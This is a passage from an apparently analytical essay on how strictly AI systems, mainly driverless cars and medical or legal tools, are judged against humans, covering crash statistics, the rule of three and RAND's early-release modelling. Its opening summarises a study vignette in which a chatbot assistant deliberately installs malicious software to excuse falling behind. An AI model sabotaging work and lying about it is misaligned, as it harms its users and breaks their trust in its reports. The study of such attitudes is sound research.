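*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether people blame all AI systems for what one does. Participants read about an assistant at work, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and in the other it installed ordinary software. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to act immorally.

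| Group rated | After a neutral act | After an immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (Study 1, 720 people) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (Study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (Study 2, 684 people) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (Study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In Study 1, one bad act damaged the reputation of the whole group, and the difference between chatbots and human assistants wasn't statistically significant. In Study 2, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants answered questions about AIs and humans in general. This time, the bad act counted against all AIs but not against all humans.

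The paper's title suggests more hostility to AI than the ratings show. Even after the immoral act, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally. In Study 1 they also judged the guilty chatbot less harshly than the guilty human (4.53 against 5.30), although the paper reports the reverse. The double standard is that participants extended blame from one AI to AIs in general more than from one person to people in general.

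It is sometimes reasonable to trust other AI systems less after one fails. If one copy of a system makes a dangerous mistake, the other copies probably will too, and even models from different companies share many errors. It makes less sense to think worse of a driverless car because a chatbot sabotaged an office computer. When systems do tend to fail together, that justifies caution whether or not the public is alarmed.

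Public attitudes can still matter to a regulator in their own right. In a democracy, people are entitled to some say in the risks they face, especially pedestrians, who can't opt out of sharing the road. Public reactions also have consequences. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of people too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 to 73 per cent between October 2017 and April 2018, a period that included a fatal crash involving an Uber test vehicle. A badly timed release could therefore cause more deaths by reducing trust than through its own crashes.

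But following public feeling can also lead to deaths. In an earlier experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, people preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of failing to one with a 1 per cent chance of failing and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. Out of 10,000 people, the preferred vaccine would leave 200 unprotected, while the other would leave 100 unprotected and harm one. Most of us would feel betrayed if a safety measure hurt us, but a regulator who acts on that feeling has to justify the choice to the extra 100 people left unprotected.

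Public demand is a weak reason to set a pass mark that the evidence doesn't support, particularly when that demand partly reflects drivers' exaggerated view of their own skill. It is a better reason to let the public see how a decision was reached. A regulator could also provide independent certification, which the British workshop participants trusted most, without raising the pass mark.

### Treating people and machines alike

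The legal scholar Ryan Abbott makes the most general case against stricter rules. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), he proposes a principle of AI legal neutrality, under which the law shouldn't discriminate between human and AI behaviour. Present laws discriminate in both directions. They can penalise self-driving vehicles that are safer than human drivers, while tax rules encourage businesses to automate even where people would give better service. Much of this bias is accidental because legislators wrote the laws with people in mind, according to *The future of artificial intelligence* (2021), a Cambridge University Press post about the book.

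Neutrality between people and machines works well as a starting point because it requires anyone who wants a stricter rule to identify a relevant difference beyond the fact that one is a machine. It works less well if it means giving both the same test, since the same score can mean different things for each. It also works less well if regulators look at one act at a time. A single robotaxi that stops at a dark junction has done nothing worse than a nervous human driver, and regulators can see the danger only by looking at the whole fleet.

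A rule that treats people and machines alike could cover correlated failure by applying to anything that can make many decisions go wrong together. If a national medical guideline recommends the wrong dose, thousands of doctors may make the same mistake in the same week. The guideline therefore needs closer scrutiny than any one doctor's judgement, just as a widely used model needs closer scrutiny than any one of its users.

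Zerilli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about transparency. Critics often object that nobody can see why an algorithm reaches a decision, but Zerilli and colleagues reply that people are opaque too. A judge's stated reasons may leave out biases the judge hasn't noticed, and appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on how much is at stake, whoever makes the decision. They give the same answer to the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. A supreme court can too, so both should meet a high standard.

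Some people would ask an algorithm for the kind of explanation people give each other. For example, an insurer's system could tell a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest policy if they had done no more than 10 per cent of their driving at night. The driver can act on that without understanding the mathematics.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but denies that this rules out a stricter standard for AI. The hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same across people, and long experience has taught us roughly how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly and come from varied data and instructions, so their hidden processes may produce failures that no human would. Hill's examples range from new and better-concealed kinds of discrimination to the destruction of humanity. Hill would want the same caution toward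 a new kind of human who was equally unpredictable, so the stricter standard isn't prejudice against machines.

Models can share many errors with one another and still differ from people, as they did on the German medical exams. That difference is enough for Hill's argument, although the evidence of shared errors may seem to conflict with Hill's claim that AI is diverse. The argument supports searching for failures that people don't make, but it doesn't show that a system should make fewer errors than a person once that search is complete.

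Engineers can also examine a machine's design in a way that nobody can examine a brain. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Investigators needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor. The kind of explanation a person might give, that the software "believed" the nose was too high, would have left this out. Certifiers have a use for such design details, though Zerilli and colleagues are probably right that most patients and borrowers do not. It makes sense to demand these details where a developer can supply them at reasonable cost, even though no doctor could provide the equivalent.

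### Higher pass marks and different checks

| Reason | Support for a higher pass mark | Support for different checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Yes, where simultaneous failures overwhelm the backup | Tests of a whole fleet, and of whether several models fail the same people |
| Cheaper improvement | Yes, but mostly as a target after approval | Larger and more frequent tests |
| The applicant's interest | Only as leniency towards people, mainly in driving | Suspension before a full investigation |
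| Risk to people who gain nothing | No, if the mark covers only total harm | A separate limit for each group at risk |
| Public demand | Weak | Independent assessment and published results |
| Unfamiliar or hidden reasoning | No | Searches for unusual failures, and access to the design |

Correlated failure is the strongest reason for a higher pass mark, and the imaginary taxis illustrate how much higher it might have to be. Suppose a stalled taxi does one unit of harm if the city can tow it that day and eleven units if it can't. On average, the independent fleet does about ten units of harm a day and the perfectly correlated fleet does 108, although the taxis in both fleets stall equally often. For the correlated fleet to do as little harm as the independent one, each of its taxis would have to stall about once in 1,080 days instead of once in 100.

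The company could get the same result by arranging to clear all 1,000 taxis on the day they stall. Average harm would then be ten units a day, even if the taxis stalled just as often. A regulator could therefore let companies choose between a much lower failure rate and a recovery plan that works when the whole fleet fails. Companies would have to prove they had achieved whichever they chose. For a recovery plan, that would require a rehearsal with many vehicles, since testing one car would show almost nothing.

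## How much evidence a comparison with humans needs

The worst harms are rare even among bad drivers, so a dangerous system can run for a long time before anyone notices. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A self-driving car three times as deadly would still have about a 72 per cent chance of covering ten million miles without killing anyone. A regulator who wants proof of safety before release therefore has to decide how long a clean record must be.

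### The rule of three

Suppose a system goes through n trials without a failure, where a trial might be a mile of driving or a patient's case. If it fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5 per cent, since any higher failure rate would make such a clean record even less likely:

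(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can say with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate is at most about 1 in 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of operations.

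To show that a car's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a developer would need about 275 million miles of driving without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). Kalra and Paddock reached the same figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

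The test would also fail many good systems. A system as safe as the average driver has a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. A developer could continue the test after a death, but would then need about 435 million miles in total to reach the same conclusion, or about 580 million after two deaths.

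A clean record shows only that a system is probably no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for harder questions.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
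| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileages in the second row are so large because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of events. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Only the mileages for crashes look achievable before release, and even those could take a test fleet years.

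A learner's driving test covers perhaps ten miles. By the rule of three, ten miles without a crash rules out only crash rates above three in ten miles, whereas the average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. The test is therefore worthless as a measurement of crash risk. But the licensing authority knows how millions of earlier learners drove after passing the same test, and the new driver has much the same eyes, reflexes and fear of injury as they did. No such record exists for the first car of a new design. California requires at least 100,000 test miles, but even 100,000 miles without a crash would be compatible with nine times the average crash rate, so the state has to rely mostly on the company's safety case.

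### Waymo's record

Waymo has now driven almost as far as RAND's first test requires, but only by putting its cars into service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, it estimates a reduction of 95 per cent, or 55 crashes.

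Those two numbers are enough to calculate both crash counts. Let E be the number of serious crashes expected of human drivers and O the number Waymo's cars had. Then E − O = 55, and since the unrounded reduction is 94.82 per cent, O is 5.18 per cent of E. So E = 55 ÷ 0.9482, or about 58, and O is about 3. The results for each city also imply three serious crashes, with two in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

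Three serious crashes is a small count, so luck may have affected it. If the cars' true average over this distance were 8.8, three or fewer would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 0.62, three or more would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. Dividing each average by 58 and subtracting the result from one gives a 95 per cent interval for the reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent.

That interval accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes. It assumes that the human figure is right and that the count of Waymo's crashes is complete. Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Three missed crashes would lower the reduction to about 90 per cent.

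### The insurers' count

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, used a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 64 crashes that people would probably have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

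After 555,000 miles in Austin, Waymo had driven too little to show whether it crashed more or less often than human drivers. It had two crashes, and human drivers would have been expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. Its true crash rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles there, and Waymo reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

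Any comparison with human drivers has to account for crashes that people don't report. Robotaxi companies must tell the federal government about even minor collisions, while the police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to compensate, but doesn't adjust the figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags. Teoh and colleagues instead read the companies' crash reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes involving all companies' automated vehicles, and counted every "maybe" against the vehicles. These judgements are subjective, but they fit the available evidence, since there were signs of police involvement in 68 per cent of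 the "yes" cases and 16 per cent of the "no" cases.

Both studies leave out freeways, but they calculate the human crash rate on city streets differently. Waymo's cars go where passengers want to go, often in dense areas with more crashes, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This adjustment, introduced in 2024, raised the human benchmarks by 18 to 29 per cent, according to Waymo (2025). Teoh and colleagues compared the cars with everyone driving in the wider urban area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland.

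The resulting benchmarks for human drivers are 3.77 injury crashes per million miles from Waymo and about 1.5 from the IIHS. The different mix of cities probably also explains some of the gap. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the lower benchmark is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes injuries the police may never have heard about, but its cars still have 55 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo therefore has an advantage under either benchmark, though the size of that advantage depends heavily on the method.

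Both studies count crashes regardless of who was at fault, for the cars and for people. This avoids arguments about blame, but it also means a crash counts against a car even if someone else caused it. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

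A car can cause a crash without touching another vehicle. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though it wasn't cleared for freeways, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV going around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count in the company's comparison even if it had happened on a city street. Human crash records also omit untouched vehicles, so the comparison is fair only if human drivers cause such crashes about as often. That assumption needs checking, because stopping in the wrong place seems to be the most common serious mistake robotaxis make.

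### Deaths

The rule of three applies only when there have been no events, but people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Reyes (2026) counts three fatal crashes through August 2026, two of them before the end of June, in a law firm's review titled *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car (Shaban, NBC Bay Area). In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and a second vehicle then struck the rider. Reyes found nothing establishing that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

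These two crashes are probably among the three serious ones in Waymo's figures, and they are too few to support a conclusion about deaths. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. Drivers who averaged six would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent cutoff for statistical significance. The calculation is rough because the cities and years don't match exactly. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately.

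### Doubts about the evidence

Waymo supplies much of the evidence about itself. It must report crashes to the federal road-safety agency, which can investigate omissions, and it publishes files that let other researchers repeat its calculations. But it discloses its mileage voluntarily, and the IIHS researchers had to use the company's figure. An honest mistake in that figure wouldn't matter much, because it would take a threefold overstatement to erase the IIHS result and about a nineteenfold one to erase the reduction in serious crashes.

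Critics can also say that the cars drive on favourable roads. None of these cities gets much snow, and the results don't include freeways. That is a good reason to limit permits to the conditions the evidence covers, as California already does. The cars also travel empty much of the time, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Nearly half of the cars in the 64 IIHS crashes had nobody inside. But empty cars can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes, because the airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

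The average driver is an easier benchmark than a careful one, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. The reduction in serious crashes is large enough that self-driving cars could still meet a much stricter standard. Newer cars are also a tougher comparison than human-driven cars as a whole, since they have better safety equipment. Waymo says a study with the insurer Swiss Re found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for its cars, over 25 million miles, than for cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

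Regulators can't use this evidence to judge other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers found 41 comparable driverless crashes involving Cruise, a competitor that has since stopped operating, but couldn't calculate a crash rate from them. Tesla withholds nearly all the important details of its crashes from the public, according to Understanding AI. Regulators should make publishing mileage a condition of any permit, since a crash count is almost useless without it.

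The most difficult objection is that the software changes. The 271 million miles go back to 2020 and combine many versions, so the current version may be better or worse than the average. The overall results have been steady. Waymo (2026) reported that over 220 million miles through March 2026, its cars had 94 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. That was 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 expected and three observed. So in the following three months, human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes and Waymo's cars had none. With no crashes, the rule of three again gives an upper bound, this time 3/8 of the human rate. On that quarter alone, Waymo can claim only that the reduction is at least about 60 per cent, and even those three months may include several versions. A regulator who required new evidence about deaths for every update would never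 approve one in time to be useful.

### Filling the gap before release

Simulation lets developers test rare events many times. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. A developer who simulates 30,000 of these incidents without a crash can put the risk at no more than 1 in 10,000 per incident, or one crash in 100 million miles. Encountering that many on the road would take 300 million miles of driving. But the result holds only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones and the estimate of one cut-in every 10,000 miles is right. It also leaves out dangers that nobody thought to simulate, such as a blackout that leaves hundreds of cars needing help at the same time.

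The choice of scenarios can also make a system look better than it is. Waymo reports that its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes people make. But the study included only scenarios in which people had crashed, so it couldn't reveal mistakes the software might make on journeys that people complete safely.

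Track tests use real brakes, sensors and weather, so they can expose errors in a simulation. But they are slow, and 30 successful stops for a child dummy show only that the car fails less than about one time in ten. Even that assumes the tests differ enough to count as separate trials. If the dummy always steps out from behind the same van, 30 runs may provide little more evidence than one.

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a developer can measure them sooner. Engineers look for hard braking, or calculate how many seconds remained before two vehicles would have collided. But it is hard to estimate crash rates from near misses, because the ratio for human drivers may not hold for software. A car with quick reactions may brake hard often and hit nothing, while a car that fails to see a pedestrian won't brake and will record no near miss before hitting them.

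Waymo's results show how inaccurate it can be to estimate serious crashes from less serious ones. Its human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would imply about ten serious ones, but there were three. Here the estimate made the cars look more dangerous than they were, but it could as easily make another system look safer than it is.

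Developers can also release a system in stages, starting with a few cars in a small area. On Waymo's benchmark, people have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A system ten times as dangerous would average about two in its first million miles, with only a 12 per cent chance of having none. A system twice as dangerous would have a 66 per cent chance of having none. An early stage can therefore catch a system that is far more dangerous than people while limiting the harm, but it will often miss one that is only somewhat worse. Ruling out that a system is worse than people takes about 14 million miles without a serious crash.

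The safety record from early stages can be misleading if a safety driver prevents crashes, because it then partly reflects that person's driving. Early stages can also miss faults that appear only when many cars operate together. Each move to a new city or to faster roads brings risks that earlier driving didn't cover, so the developer can't assume the whole record still applies.

### When nobody knows the right answer

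A medical error, unlike a car crash, may go unnoticed. If a doctor or a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient, the patient may recover anyway, go to a different hospital or become seriously ill years later. Hospitals usually don't do a biopsy when a scan looks clear, so they learn much more about false alarms than about missed cancers.

When the correct diagnoses are unknown, researchers often use those of a panel of doctors instead. Suppose the panel misdiagnoses four patients out of 100. A system that diagnosed everyone correctly would score 96 per cent, while one that matched the panel, mistakes included, would score 100. Once a system is about as good as the experts, researchers can no longer tell whether it is better by measuring how often it agrees with them, and have to follow what happens to patients instead.

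Comparing AI systems with humans takes large trials. In the Kenyan clinics that tested an AI assistant, treatment failed for about 2 per cent of patients. A trial would need roughly 27,000 patients, nearly three times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in failures. Even a trial that large would provide little evidence about harms that affect one patient in 10,000.

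Anyone can check for some errors in legal work, such as a missed deadline or an invented case. If reviewers checked 3,000 citations and found none invented, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. Most legal advice can't be assessed by counting errors this way. Winning or losing a case is an unreliable measure of a lawyer's skill, which is partly why the Nevada researchers had to rely on ratings. A badly drafted clause does no harm unless there is a dispute, perhaps ten years later. And a client who accepts a settlement on a chatbot's advice will never find out what the court would have awarded.

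## What waiting costs and what early release risks

Evidence about rare harms takes years to collect, and while a regulator waits for it, people die in crashes that a safer system might have prevented. The regulator can err by approving a system that does net harm or by refusing one that would do net good. Newspapers can name the victims of a wrong approval, but nobody knows who would have lived if a wrongly refused system had been approved. Officials therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the expected harms and benefits justify.

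### Counting both mistakes

For self-driving cars, the yearly benefit is

deaths avoided = D × s × g

Here D is the number of road deaths a year, s is the share of driving the system takes over, and g is its safety gain, the proportion by which its death rate is lower than that of the drivers it replaces. If the system is more dangerous than those drivers, g is negative.

NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. The table applies the formula to a good system with half the human death rate (g = 0.5) and a bad one with twice the human rate (g = −1). Waymo's crash record suggests a gain of more than half, but its cars haven't driven enough miles to establish their death rate.

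| Share of driving replaced | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006% (roughly Waymo's share in mid-2026) | 1 death avoided a year | 2 deaths added |
| 1% | 183 avoided | 366 added |
| 10% | 1,832 avoided | 3,664 added |

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 200 million a year out of an American total of 3.3 trillion. A fleet that size can save only one or two lives a year. Waiting would lead to many more deaths if it also delayed the fleet's growth. Suppose the good system would eventually do a tenth of all driving, and a year's delay pushes back each stage of that growth by a year. The delay would then lead to about 1,832 additional deaths in total, most of them long after the decision.

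The number of lives driverless cars could save also shrinks as roads get safer for other reasons. Traffic deaths fell from 43,230 in 2021 to 36,640 in 2025, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a further 2.5 per cent drop in the first half of 2026. Driverless cars are far too rare to explain this decline.

A regulator doesn't know in advance whether a system is the good one or the bad one. If q is the probability that it is good, approval is the better choice when

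q × B × R > (1 − q) × H × A

B is the number of deaths the good system would prevent each year, and R is how many years a wrong refusal would last. H is the number of deaths the bad system would add each year, and A is how many years a wrong approval would last.

At 1 per cent of driving, B is 183 and H is 366. If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal would each last a year, the regulator should approve only if it is more than 67 per cent sure that the system is good. If it could correct a wrong approval in six months, but a wrong refusal would last two years, it needs to be only 33 per cent sure. The certainty a regulator needs therefore depends on how quickly it can reverse each mistake as well as on how much harm the mistake does.

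A large fleet would expose a bad system quickly. If the system did 1 per cent of driving, it would kill about 61 people a month where human drivers would have killed about 31. In a fleet of Waymo's present size, it would kill about four people a year instead of two, and the difference could look like bad luck for years. The small fleet would still do far less harm before anyone noticed, because a large fleet would keep driving while officials collected reports and acted on them.

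### RAND's case against waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made a much more detailed calculation in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that, across 500 scenarios, early release saved more lives over the first years in most of them and over the long term in all of them. In some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

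Two scenarios show how releasing self-driving cars early could save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. In the first, cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, do 80 per cent of American driving by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80 per cent of driving in 30 years instead of 40, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

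The 10 per cent advantage itself accounts for few of the extra 520,000 lives saved. Cars with that advantage would prevent about 180 deaths a year at today's rates if they did 5 per cent of all driving. The early start matters because people take decades to replace their cars, and by the time most have done so, the cars on sale are far safer. Kalra and Groves also assumed that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, so early release makes them safer sooner.

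In Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the user chooses how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. Those rates are assumptions, not forecasts. Another input is whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have. If they can't, early models keep their original faults.

Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that the cars would improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but later experience has cast doubt on this. In the insurers' study, Waymo's driverless cars already had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers over their first 50 million miles, which was less than a thousandth of one per cent of American driving in those years. Waymo came close to RAND's 75 per cent standard, at least for crashes in general, with a tiny fleet, but it did so on public roads with no driver in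 the car. Its record supports small early permits, and gives little support either to keeping cars on test tracks or to selling mediocre ones to everybody.

RAND's reasoning can also support releasing a system that is more dangerous than human drivers. Suppose a system 20 per cent more dangerous than people did 1 per cent of driving for a year. It would add about 73 deaths. If the experience brought forward by one year a system that was 80 per cent safer than people and did a tenth of all driving, it would save about 2,900 lives. The total favours release, but the 73 would die, without being asked, so that strangers could be safer later. A regulator never needs to make that trade if developers can learn nearly as much from a small fleet of safe cars.

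RAND discloses that Kalra's husband, who had worked on Google's driverless car, was president of a robotics company that developed self-driving vehicles. It states that neither he nor his employers influenced the research. Kalra didn't recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver, because a crash could cause a backlash that halts the whole industry. Kalra thought the right moment was probably somewhere between that point and near-perfection.

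### Letting the stakes set the threshold

Drug regulators have faced the same choice for much longer. They usually accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial by luck, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that figure would be if it depended on the harm done by approving an ineffective drug and by rejecting an effective one. They got 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By their estimates, the usual threshold is much too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient for prostate cancer drugs.

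*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, explains the calculation. It compares the harm of approving a useless drug, which exposes patients to side effects, with the harm of rejecting a useful one, which leaves them with the disease. It values the side effects at 0.07 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. For the disease, it adds the number of deaths to the years people live with disability, weighted by severity, and divides the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. It assumes that the drug is as likely to work as not, then finds the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

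| Disease | Harm per patient of refusing a useful drug | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Refusing a useful drug for pancreatic cancer does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, which doctors can often treat already, it does less harm. In the same calculation, adding one patient to each half of the trial delays a useful drug for everyone, which does 0.004 per cent as much harm as refusing it altogether. Adding a thousand patients to each half does 4 per cent as much harm, which is why the best trials for the deadliest diseases are small.

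The exact thresholds deserve some scepticism, though the ranking of the diseases is more believable. The calculation counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of refusing a drug, but the hypothetical drug has only a modest effect. A drug that gives someone with pancreatic cancer two more months doesn't remove 0.71 of harm, so 27.9 per cent is probably too lenient.

American regulators have since become more open to part of this approach. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains that the FDA published guidance on Bayesian methods for medical devices in 2010, but only recently did the same for drugs. These methods combine a trial's results with what researchers already knew. The drug guidance focuses mainly on how to judge whether a drug is safe and effective, which is a separate question from whether patients with nothing to lose should get a lower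 threshold.

For AI, the equivalent of the disease is what people would have without the system. A regulator could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a diagnostic tool in a district with no doctor than for the same tool in a teaching hospital.

### What the simple model leaves out

One omission is the backlash that Kalra feared, and the evidence for it so far is mixed. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company hadn't been open about the dragging, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. But Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. Regulators and passengers evidently distinguished between the companies, which should limit the damage from any single failure, though perhaps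 not from a failure by the market leader.

Extra travel is easier to calculate. If robotaxis are cheap and convenient, people will take trips they wouldn't otherwise have taken, or give up the bus. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that total deaths could then rise even if the cars are moderately safer than human drivers, and prefers to count deaths per person instead of deaths per mile. If each mile of replaced driving leads to e extra miles, the formula becomes

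deaths avoided = D × s × [1 − (1 + e)(1 − g)]

The benefit disappears when e reaches g ÷ (1 − g). For a system that is 10 per cent safer, 11 per cent more travel cancels the gain. With a system that is 50 per cent safer, travel could double before deaths rose, and with one that is 80 per cent safer, it could increase fivefold. Extra travel is therefore a serious objection to releasing a barely safer car, but the objection weakens as the car gets safer. Some of the extra trips would also benefit people who couldn't travel before.

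Early approval may also lock in a poor system. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Society tolerates young drivers because they are few and soon improve, and because other drivers make allowances for them. If software of that standard did all the driving, crashes would increase, yet a recall might be impossible because regulators could find no specific defect. Even a system that is slightly better than people can do harm by keeping out a safer rival. If a system 10 per cent safer than human drivers does a tenth of all driving in place of one 80 per cent safer, about 2,600 more people die each year. A permit that expires unless the system meets a higher standard would reduce that risk.

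People who rely on a system may also lose the skill to work without it. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI arrived. The study compared two periods, so some other change between them may explain the drop. If the effect is real, withdrawing a faulty system does more harm the longer doctors have used it, because they have become less skilled at working without it. In the approval rule, a wrong approval would then keep causing deaths after the regulator had corrected it.

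Once a car is no worse than human drivers overall, Koopman would not delay its release to make it safer still. The car would also have to meet several other conditions, such as driving defensively, obeying the rules of the road and not moving risk onto pedestrians. That seems right, provided the regulator sets each condition at a level that a developer can meet and show it has met.

### Who keeps driverless cars out

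Some places have kept out driverless taxis that already work elsewhere. Popa (2026) reports in *New York City has defeated Waymo* that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities but none in New York City, where the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions oppose it. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial pilots in the state outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later.

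Massachusetts state officials met labour leaders, including those of a union that represents more than 70,000 app-based drivers, and then dropped a clause in an economic development bill that would have legalised driverless ride services, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) describes how unions rallied in October in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where several groups warned a committee about economic and safety risks.

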